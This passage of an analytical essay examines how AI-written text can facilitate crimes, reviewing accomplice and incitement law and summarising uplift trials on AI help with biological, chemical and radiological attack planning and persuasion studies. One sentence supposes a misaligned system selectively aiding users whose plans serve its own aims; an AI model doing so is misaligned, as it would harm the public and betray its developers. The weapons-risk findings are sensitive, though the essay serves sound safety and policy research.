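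Several philosophers of law reject the idea that a free choice breaks the chain of causation. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, compares asking a friend who is 60% likely to comply to kill an enemy to building a machine that has a 60% chance of killing him. If the enemy dies, the basis for blame seems the same in both cases. Capps (2024), in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, would stop punishing accomplices for someone else's act and judge them only by what they did and intended. Kadish also came to doubt that the traditional view was "convincing on a rational level", but thought it was too deeply rooted for the law to ignore.

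The critics have the stronger argument when the aim is to count harm, though that doesn't settle whether the writer should go to prison. The N × w × p model gives the same result whether or not a free decision comes between a text and a fire, because the text has made the fire more likely either way.

### Wanting the crime or only knowing about it

In *People v. Beeman*, a California man told two others about the contents and layout of his sister-in-law's house. They burgled it, and there was evidence that he had known they intended to. He said he had not meant to help them. The trial judge told the jury that knowing about the plan was enough to convict him, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1984, holding that an accomplice must also have the purpose of committing, encouraging or facilitating the crime.

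Beeman's part in the burglary is a human version of the warehouse case, since the burglars needed facts, not persuasion. Whether such a helper is guilty depends on where they are tried. Missouri requires that the helper act with the purpose of promoting the crime, while Washington State requires only that the helper know their action will promote or facilitate it. Federal courts have alternated between these two standards since at least 1870.

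Kadish gives three reasons for requiring purpose. The requirement ensures that the helper is about as blameworthy as the offender. It protects ordinary businesses, such as a telephone company that may know some of its lines serve illegal bookmakers. It also reflects an individualist belief that people should not have to limit their lawful conduct because of what others might do with it.

The second reason weakens as crimes become more serious. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court suggested that the operator of a telephone answering service might be guilty on knowledge alone if he kept serving customers he knew were using it for ransom demands or heroin sales. Some states have a separate, lesser crime of "facilitation". New York's version covers someone who provides the means or opportunity for a crime, "believing it probable" that the recipient intends to commit one, and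 in fact helps the recipient commit a felony.

One of Kadish's invented cases is even closer to the position of an AI developer. A bedridden man needs some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a career burglar and asks him to fetch them. The man doesn't want a burglary but knows there is a serious risk of one, and the burglar later returns and steals the cash. Under the usual rules the man is not an accomplice, because he was only reckless. Kadish finds no decisive objection in principle to punishing some reckless help, but he opposes a broad law against it because America already overuses criminal punishment.

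A proposal for the Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template, would have made knowing help a crime only if it "substantially facilitates" the offence. Without that limit, someone who showed an arsonist how to fasten a seat belt on the way to the fire could be guilty of arson. The arsonist could easily have got that help elsewhere, and comparing a chatbot's answers with a search engine's tests whether the same is true of them.

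Most of these rules developed around material help, such as guns, keys, cars and cash. Their drafters worried about free speech mainly when dealing with encouragement. The D.C. draft requires encouragement to concern "specific conduct", so a general call to revolt isn't enough. New York's facilitation law leaves out encouragement, apparently to avoid discouraging lawful speech. A text-only system doesn't fit this division between material help and speech, because it can help people only through words.

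### Incitement and the murder manual

The leading American case on encouraging crime in public is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for saying at a filmed rally that revenge might be taken against the government. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

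If a person had written the chatbot's replies in the brother's case, this test would probably protect them. The replies made arson seem fair over several evenings, but they never urged him to act at once. The requirement that harm be imminent was designed for an orator addressing a crowd. It gives the most protection to slow persuasion, which may be more effective in private conversation.

Courts have not always protected private encouragement. In *When The AI Says To Kill*, McHugh (2026) describes the case of Michelle Carter, who received a 15-month sentence in Massachusetts in 2017 for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. She knew he was having second thoughts during the attempt and told him to continue, which is a clear case of reinforcing directed at one person.

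*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) dealt with instructions for murder. In 1993, James Perry killed an eight-year-old disabled boy, the boy's mother and his nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired Perry because he wanted his son's trust fund of nearly $2 million. Perry had never killed anyone before, and he followed at least 20 instructions from *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a book published by Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

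Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would bar the lawsuit whatever Paladin had intended. For that argument only, it stipulated that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, and that it had known and intended that they would use the book to plan and carry out contract killings. It added that it also sold to novelists, police officers and people who enjoyed reading about crime.

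The trial court applied the *Brandenburg* test and dismissed the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) reports that the judge found the book repugnant but saw nothing in it that amounted to a command to kill immediately, and that Perry had bought it a year before the murders. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed. It treated the claim as one about assistance, which could proceed without an imminent threat, and relied heavily on what Paladin had admitted about its intentions.

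The ruling only allowed the case to go to a jury. Paladin settled in 1999, before a jury heard the case, for an undisclosed sum in the millions and agreed to stop selling the book. The case therefore established that instructions can lose constitutional protection even if they do not incite anyone, but it did not decide whether Paladin was liable.

*Rice v. Paladin* is also not purely a case about informing, because the appeals court objected to the book's "palpable entreaties to violent crime" as well as to its instructions. In the opinion's conclusion, which Frissell (1997) reposted to a mailing list in *RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES*, the court describes the book as "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals". Few general reference works, and no general-purpose chatbot, would fit that description.

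### Laws about information itself

*Rice* is one example of a much larger problem that the American law professor Eugene Volokh named "crime-facilitating speech". He defines this as communication that, "intentionally or not", conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some people to commit crimes or other harms, or to get away with them, according to a talk announcement from Stanford CIS (2004), a law school research centre. This is nearly the same as informing, except that the speaker need not have a particular reader in mind. According to the announcement, the Supreme Court had never directly considered the question.

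Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) shows how broad this category of speech is. It includes bomb recipes, lock-picking manuals, crime novels, reports of security flaws, newspaper stories that name a witness, and advice to protesters to go limp when the police drag them away. Nearly all of this speech also has lawful uses.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), prohibits some of this speech where it concerns explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. It has two branches:

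- **Intent.** A person may not teach or distribute the information, even to the general public, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence.
- **Knowledge.** A person may not give the information to a particular recipient while knowing that this recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

Under the first branch, the speaker must want someone to commit the crime, but need not know who will. Under the second, the speaker must know that the recipient intends the crime, but need not care whether it happens. A speaker can be guilty under either branch even if no one attempts an attack. Volokh cites Austin, a website operator who pleaded guilty under the first branch.

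Intent is hard to prove, and Volokh warns against guessing at it. Two people may publish the same security flaw, one to help burglars and the other to shame the manufacturer into fixing it. In *United States v. McDanel*, prosecutors asked an appeals court to overturn a conviction they had won, because they had not shown that the defendant meant to help anyone break in.

Volokh would protect most crime-facilitating speech, with three exceptions. The first, as Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading* summarizes it, is speech to a few people "who the speaker knows are likely to use it" for a crime or to escape punishment. The others are information with almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords, and information that could lead to extraordinarily severe harm, such as nuclear or biological attacks. The first exception closely matches the knowledge branch of § 842(p). Volokh's later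 post, *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, describes that branch as dealing with giving information to particular people.

#### Encouragement and usefulness in British law

Section 2 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 separates encouragement from help more explicitly than any of these American rules. It makes circulating a "terrorist publication" an offence. A text qualifies if some of its likely readers may understand it as encouraging them to commit terrorism, or if it is useful for terrorism and some readers would understand it to be there wholly or mainly for that purpose. A train timetable is useful to a bomber but does not qualify, because readers would not think it was there for that purpose.

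The person who circulates the text must intend to encourage or assist terrorism, or be reckless about doing so. The text need not actually encourage anyone, and nobody need use it. The Act gives a defence to people, such as librarians, who circulate a text without endorsing it and without intending to encourage terrorism. This defence covers texts that count as encouragement, but not texts that are useful to terrorists. This makes sense, because a reader may find a call to violence less persuasive if the person passing it on plainly disagrees with it, but that disagreement does not make a bomb recipe any less useful.

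#### Code for printing guns

Computer code raises a further difficulty because, as Volokh notes, a computer can run it "without a human reading it". He contrasts code with descriptions in ordinary language, which are dangerous because people can understand them.

Defense Distributed, a company that promotes home-made firearms, put the code for a 3D-printed gun online in 2013, and people downloaded it more than 100,000 times within days. In 2018, New Jersey ordered the company to stop making such code available to the state's residents. The company sued and lost, and an appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause's opinion, which McHugh quotes, rejected "a blanket protection because 'code is speech'". She left open whether some gun code might be protected, but found that the company had not made that case.

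The ruling matters more for chatbots that write programs or design files than for those that explain things, since someone with a printer can use a design without understanding much of it.

### A chatbot in the speaker's place

The table applies some of these rules to the two invented fires, as if a person had written what the chatbot wrote. It splits the warehouse case by whether the woman mentions her plan, and it leaves aside any free-speech defence to the last three rules. Section 842(p) and the Terrorism Act would not apply, because neither fire involves explosives or terrorism.

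| Rule | Brother's workshop | Warehouse, plan not mentioned | Warehouse, plan mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement (*Brandenburg*) | Probably protected | Not advocacy | Not advocacy |
| Accomplice, purpose required | Guilty if the writer wanted the fire | Not guilty | Guilty only if the writer wanted the fire |
| Accomplice, knowledge enough | Guilty if the writer knew it would promote the fire | Not guilty | Guilty |
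| New York facilitation | Not covered | Not guilty | Guilty |

Rules that require intent are the hardest to apply when a chatbot replaces the person. The legal scholar Adam Kunz told McHugh that coercion legally requires intent, and that AI cannot currently have it. A court could look at the developer's intent instead, but few developers want their customers to commit arson. Rules based on purpose would then rarely apply when a chatbot gives information to criminals, unless a company had marketed it to them. Nor would they cover a misaligned system that gave better help to users whose plans served its aims, because the developer would not share those aims. Lawmakers could avoid this problem with liability rules that don't require intent, like those that already apply to many defective products.

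It is easier to settle what a chatbot can "know" about a reader, at least from the conversation alone. Suppose the ten willing readers among 10 million in the earlier invented example are would-be arsonists, and five of them ask how a certain fire alarm fails. Suppose one in 10,000 of the other readers also asks. That is about 1,000 people, mostly installers, landlords and the curious. About one in 200 of those who ask is then willing, compared with one in a million of all readers. Asking the question is strong evidence of intent, but it falls far short of showing that a crime is probable, let alone certain.

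If the woman announced her plan, a person who answered her would know about it, and the rules based on knowledge would apply. She therefore has good reason to keep quiet about it or to claim to be an installer. A developer may also have a reason not to investigate closely, if doing so could give it knowledge that made it liable.

Recklessness is harder to assess because it depends on whether one considers a single answer or all of them. The Model Penal Code defines it as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A shopkeeper who sold one alarm manual, with a 1 in 200 chance that the buyer was an arsonist, would hardly be reckless. A developer whose system answers all 1,005 people can expect to help five arsonists. The system also helps about 1,000 others, some of whom will use the answer to prevent fires, which bears on whether the risk is justifiable. Traditional cases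 seldom raise this question because few people give the same private advice a thousand times.

The size of the audience is similarly ambiguous. *Hit Man* was the same for every buyer, and Paladin could not know which of them were killers. A chatbot writes for one person at a time, often after that person has explained what the answer is for, so its conversation with a user who says they plan arson fits Volokh's exception for speech to a few known offenders. The developer's position is more like Paladin's, because it knows that some of its users intend harm but usually not which ones.

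If a chatbot repeats information that anyone can find, that should count in its favour. Volokh used this reasoning to justify giving the addresses of crime-facilitating web pages, since readers could find them with quick searches anyway. According to the Berkman Center's notes from a talk, *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a search for *Hit Man* found about eight copies online after its publisher had been taken to court. But Perry couldn't ask the book what to do when his situation differed from the one it described. An answer fitted to one person's plan may not exist anywhere else, even if every fact in it is already available.

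Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is disputed. Character.AI argued that it does in a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, and a judge rejected that defence before the company agreed to settle. Volokh, who supported the company, argued that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, in which case the protection would not require a chatbot to have rights.

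### Blame and risk

The warehouse columns in the table show different levels of guilt but the same danger to the warehouse. The woman learns the same thing about the alarm whether or not she mentions her plan, so the answer raises p by the same amount. A rule based on the speaker's state of mind can assign blame fairly and still be a poor guide to how much harm a text does.

A finding of liability also does not show that the text made a difference. Perry followed the manual in detail, but that does not prove he would have refused the job or failed without it. He had already agreed to kill for money, and he was caught despite using the book. An accomplice's help only has to be something that could have contributed to the crime, so a court need not estimate uplift. The legal scholar Glanville Williams acknowledged this gap between law and science. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) recounts that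 he defended the principle that a free choice breaks the chain of causes, while insisting that it was not "a scientific theory about the universe".

Legal protection is equally weak evidence that speech is safe. Volokh would protect much speech that, by his own definition, makes crime easier, because restricting it would do too much harm to everyone else. For example, a court can protect a lock-picking manual without finding that it is useless to burglars.

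The cases establish that a person can take part in a crime by informing without persuading. The burglars who listened to Beeman had already decided to commit the crime. Legislators have also written separate rules for this kind of help. But court records can't show how common it is, because they leave out offenders who were never caught, those whose sources nobody traced, and the many people who read the same information and did nothing.

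Even good crime statistics may not isolate the effect of a text. McHugh cites federal figures showing that the number of untraceable "ghost guns" used in crimes rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. They include guns assembled from kits, and the figures don't show how many depended on downloaded code or how many of their owners would otherwise have used an ordinary gun.

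## Experiments on whether AI answers make people more capable

Court records seldom show whether an offender would have succeeded without help. A controlled trial can estimate how much an AI helps by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the AI. Most of these trials, known as uplift trials, concern biology, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

In an uplift trial, the researchers choose the goal, so the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone to pursue it. A student who signs up to plan an imaginary attack has no wish to hurt anyone, but in the N × w × p model, every participant counts as willing during the trial. Since w is the same in both groups, any real difference in their results has to come from p, which makes these trials tests of informing. They can't measure p directly, because researchers may not let participants carry out an attack. Researchers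 instead use substitutes, such as correct answers to hard questions, experts' marks for a written plan, or success at harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

### Early trials

The first controlled trials were small, and most graded only text. In a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the two sets of plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). In OpenAI's trial that year, with 50 experts and 50 students, GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

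Anthropic got a different result in 2025, according to Gupta and colleagues' survey of past trials. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten people, so these ratios are very uncertain. Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous degree of help from Opus 4 and released it with stricter safeguards, according to a summary of the company's *System card* (2025).

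### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A good written plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people doing laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block harmful prompts and answers.

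The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which novices had used AI.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

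The trial left open whether AI made a difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly lowering the success rate or greatly raising it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than any of them expected, and because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

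The results for individual tasks look somewhat better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, but excluding the dropouts weakens randomization's protection against bias.

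Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main test. Still, it provides the best available estimate for physical work, and it suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to triple novices' chance of success.

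AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. Whether this matters for harm depends on what stops people. Someone who ran out of time at a late step might finish with another month, but someone who lacks a skill the last step requires has gained little by reaching it.

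Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. AI's reputation for usefulness could still raise w among people who have never tried it for the task they have in mind.

### Answering questions at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains on work that people can finish at a computer. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or wrote code for biological design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each normally did one task, either with AI or without it.

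AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

In a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while biologists without AI scored 31%. In a virology test, the corresponding scores were 28%, 5% and 22%. Novices with AI outscored the biologists in both tests, but the biologists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these results don't show that AI gave novices a virologist's expertise.

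The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. Many participants checked the answers or compared several models, and those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. The main exception was *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of hard academic questions, where novices using AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have helped them.

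Uplift can grow even if the models stay the same, because people learn to use them better. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore show much less uplift than practised users could get from the same system.

AI also made people more confident, though both groups were overconfident. When they reported complete certainty, people with AI were right about 45% of the time and people without it about 35%. A person planning a real attack with AI could therefore have a better chance of succeeding than without it and still badly overestimate that chance.

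### Why the laboratory result is smaller

The two trials' different measures don't explain the gap between their results. Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.62, below the increase in accuracy of about 3.5 times that Zhang and colleagues found.

The two trials' results differ partly because a novice can get full marks on a test by copying a model's correct answer, but a novice with correct lab instructions still has to keep cells alive for weeks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes from the two trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

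People often attribute the rest of the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from experience and is hard to write down. If this is the main obstacle, better text will not help much. But the conversations in the laboratory trial suggest that the AI's frequent errors were also a cause. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups' orders were correct about equally often.

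The biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND later reviewed these conversations in detail. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate. In the paper's example, a mid-2025 model chooses the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current systems, because wrong advice is an obstacle that developers are already removing as they improve their products. Finding out how many more novices would succeed today would take a new trial.

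Some researchers also question how much of a barrier tacit knowledge ever was. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The laboratory trial supports this in part. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI taught themselves. But only five of the 76 people in that group completed the three central tasks. Individual skills seem easier to learn than many writers assumed, but completing a whole sequence of tasks remains hard.

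High test scores may also overstate how much a model can help someone working in a lab. Tests such as those in Zhang and colleagues' trial mostly use clear questions written by experts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, points out that real laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from the figures in published papers may miss.

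In a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that describes the method. Novices without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, which is no real difference. They suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right source, which participants no longer needed to do. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it fits the view that AI's advantage over a library lies largely in locating and sorting information.

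How well either trial's results apply to another crime depends on what makes that crime difficult. The woman with the warehouse needs a fact about a fire alarm and very little manual skill, so her task is more like answering a test question than growing cells. A small effect in a virology laboratory is therefore no reason to expect AI to have a small effect on arson.

### Help with a new plan and with an existing one

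Gupta and colleagues ran their trial at Amazon, using a model that the company had not yet released, and measured help with new plans separately from help with existing ones. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 527 participants with little or no relevant training wrote the plans. There were three groups:

- **Control group.** Participants wrote a plan in one day with an ordinary search engine.
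- **AI group.** Participants wrote a plan in one day with the model.
- **Crossover group.** Participants wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

Comparing the AI group with everyone who planned without the model measures the effect on new plans, while comparing the crossover group's first and second versions measures the effect on existing plans. A panel of 67 experts in the science or in terrorism and crime graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

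Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the full scale, both for new plans and for existing ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and by a small margin.

| Type of attack | AI help that experts rated expert-level | Chance of delivery, technical experts | Chance of delivery, operational experts | Material uplift |
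|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 23% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 25% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 25% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 14% | No |

The two middle columns give the experts' average estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted plan would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear case, the stolen material. They do not measure how much AI raises that chance compared with a search engine. The estimates are also uncertain, since the operational experts thought biological plans more than three times as likely to work as the technical experts did.

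High ratings for an AI's answers do not prove that the answers make people more capable. In the chemical experiment, experts rated 69% of the AI's help as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but the participants' plans were not materially better than plans made with a search engine.

A finding of "no material uplift" can still include some uplift. The operational side of the chemical plans improved when people revised them with AI, but the result failed the overall test. In at least one type of attack, AI significantly improved results in one comparison and worsened them in the other. A rule that requires both comparisons to agree would miss a system that helps only with starting plans or only with repairing them, and either kind of help could matter in a real case.

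The comparison for existing plans also has a flaw in the opposite direction. The crossover group got four more hours as well as the model, and nobody spent a second day revising a plan without AI, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. A fourth group that revised its plans with a search engine would have separated the two effects.

Amazon added training and filters aimed at the radiological problem before wider release. Gupta and colleagues report that the model then stayed below their limits.

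### Results for newer models

The models that Hong, Zhang and their colleagues tested are now old. On the virology test where assisted novices scored 28%, Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, scored 58%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists scores for 13 models that anyone can download. All of them scored between 48% and 61% on a test about dangerous human pathogens, where the experts' reference score is 31%. Comparisons with earlier scores are rough because the test versions have changed, but both groups of models clearly know more than earlier ones did.

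Trials with people have produced less dramatic results. Anthropic ran two for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on writing virology protocols and one on planning a biological catastrophe. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in the protocols, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, so the newer model did not always help more. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and no plan in the second trial was both much improved by the AI's help and likely to succeed. A protocol with four critical errors still fails, but a knowledgeable person would have less to correct than in one with seven.

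Anthropic's later judgements rest more on expert opinion than on controlled comparisons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though the company says it can't be fully confident of this. Biology experts who tested the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it zero.

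When one of three experts disagrees so completely, their scores are weak evidence about the model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, objects that the conclusion about novel weapons depends heavily on such exercises, which may have involved fewer than ten experts.

Another exercise for Mythos 5.1 tested whether AI can substitute for specialist knowledge. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so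 we don't know how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without AI.

The model sometimes gave figures that were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten, and it reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to question the advice caught more of these errors, while others included them in their plans. If this pattern holds generally, people who already know a good deal may gain the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that users with some university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies.

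Reflection AI published the newest of these trials in November 2026. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's own model, and ten used Kimi K3, which anyone can download. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. However, 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounts for most of the difference. If that person would have done as well with either model, there was a 50% chance that they would end up in the Kimi K3 group.

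Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't establish that because no participants worked with the internet alone, so it measures only what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. The many scores of zero still suggest that five hours with these models is too little for most novices to write a workable plan.

### What volunteers can't show

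Assigning participants a goal keeps their motives from affecting the result, but it also hides any effect that answers have on motives, for example by making harm look easier. Real attackers may behave differently from volunteers. Some will be more driven, and others will be frightened, secretive or unstable in ways that make careful work harder.

Volunteers also stop working when the trial ends. Participants in the Amazon study had six hours to write a plan, and Gupta and colleagues reminded the experts who marked it that a real attacker might have weeks or months. Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks but did not allow them to study the subject at home. With more time, the benefit of using AI might grow, or people without AI might catch up, and a short trial can't show which would happen. If an AI keeps a discouraged person working, the trial will also record the result as greater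 capability, even though part of the effect comes from reinforcing the person's resolve.

In other ways, the trials were easier than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and their participants never had to hide what they were doing or combine the separate tasks into one project. This could make their success rates higher than an attacker's, while having months less time than an attacker would make them lower. These errors may not cancel out, and they may affect p₀ and p₁ by different amounts.

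Most participants in these experiments worked alone. In the laboratory trial, they could read online forums but not post questions. A real group can divide the work and may include someone who recognizes bad advice. Anthropic's exercises suggest that having such a person is valuable. RAND's early study used teams, but with models from 2023.

Trials provide the least evidence about rare, skilled users. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with much relevant training, partly because they thought including already capable people would exaggerate the effect of AI. A randomized trial could avoid that by comparing experts who have AI with equally qualified experts who don't. Their other reason is stronger. Company safety policies mostly focus on whether a model makes people dangerous who weren't before. But raising an expert's chance of success from 10% to 20% adds more danger than raising a novice's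 from zero to 1%.

Even among novices, a few people may account for most of the risk. Suppose that AI raises the chance of success from zero to 50% for one person in a hundred and does nothing for the rest. A trial of 77 people would have a 46% chance of including no such person. The average success rate would rise by only half a percentage point, which a trial of that size could not detect. Yet three of the 300 willing people a year in the earlier estimate for a billion users would be of this kind, and together they would cause an average of 1.5 additional successful attacks.

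## Experiments on whether AI text changes what people think and do

Uplift trials measure how well participants can reach a goal they are given, while persuasion trials measure whether participants' views or choices change. In a typical persuasion trial, researchers ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to an AI that argues for one side. These trials provide evidence about w in the N × w × p model.

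They do so only indirectly, because w concerns a particular harmful act, whereas the trials mostly concern political opinions, small donations and conspiracy theories.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at changing minds. In three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

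AI did better than every group of human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
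| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Many of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI also persuaded 48% of those who began opposed to a policy to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

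The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

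Donating money is better evidence of influence than ticking a box, but the donations were only a few pence, to a children's charity that few people would object to. The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave 12.9 pence more on average. Some of them may have been inclined to give anyway, so the AI may have partly reinforced existing inclinations.

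In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. These results are more reassuring about attacks that take months to prepare, which need a lasting change of mind, than about acts someone can carry out the same evening, such as setting fire to a workshop.

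### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most persuasion trials, participants agree to a conversation in which the AI does little except argue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

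Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

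The result probably reflects both how well the chatbot argued and how often it had the chance. Most people seldom need to discuss economic policy with a chatbot, while the man in the brother's case raises the inheritance himself, evening after evening. The experiment is good evidence that covert argument has little effect on people who rarely bring up the subject, but much weaker evidence about someone who keeps returning to a grievance.

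### Facts as a means of persuasion

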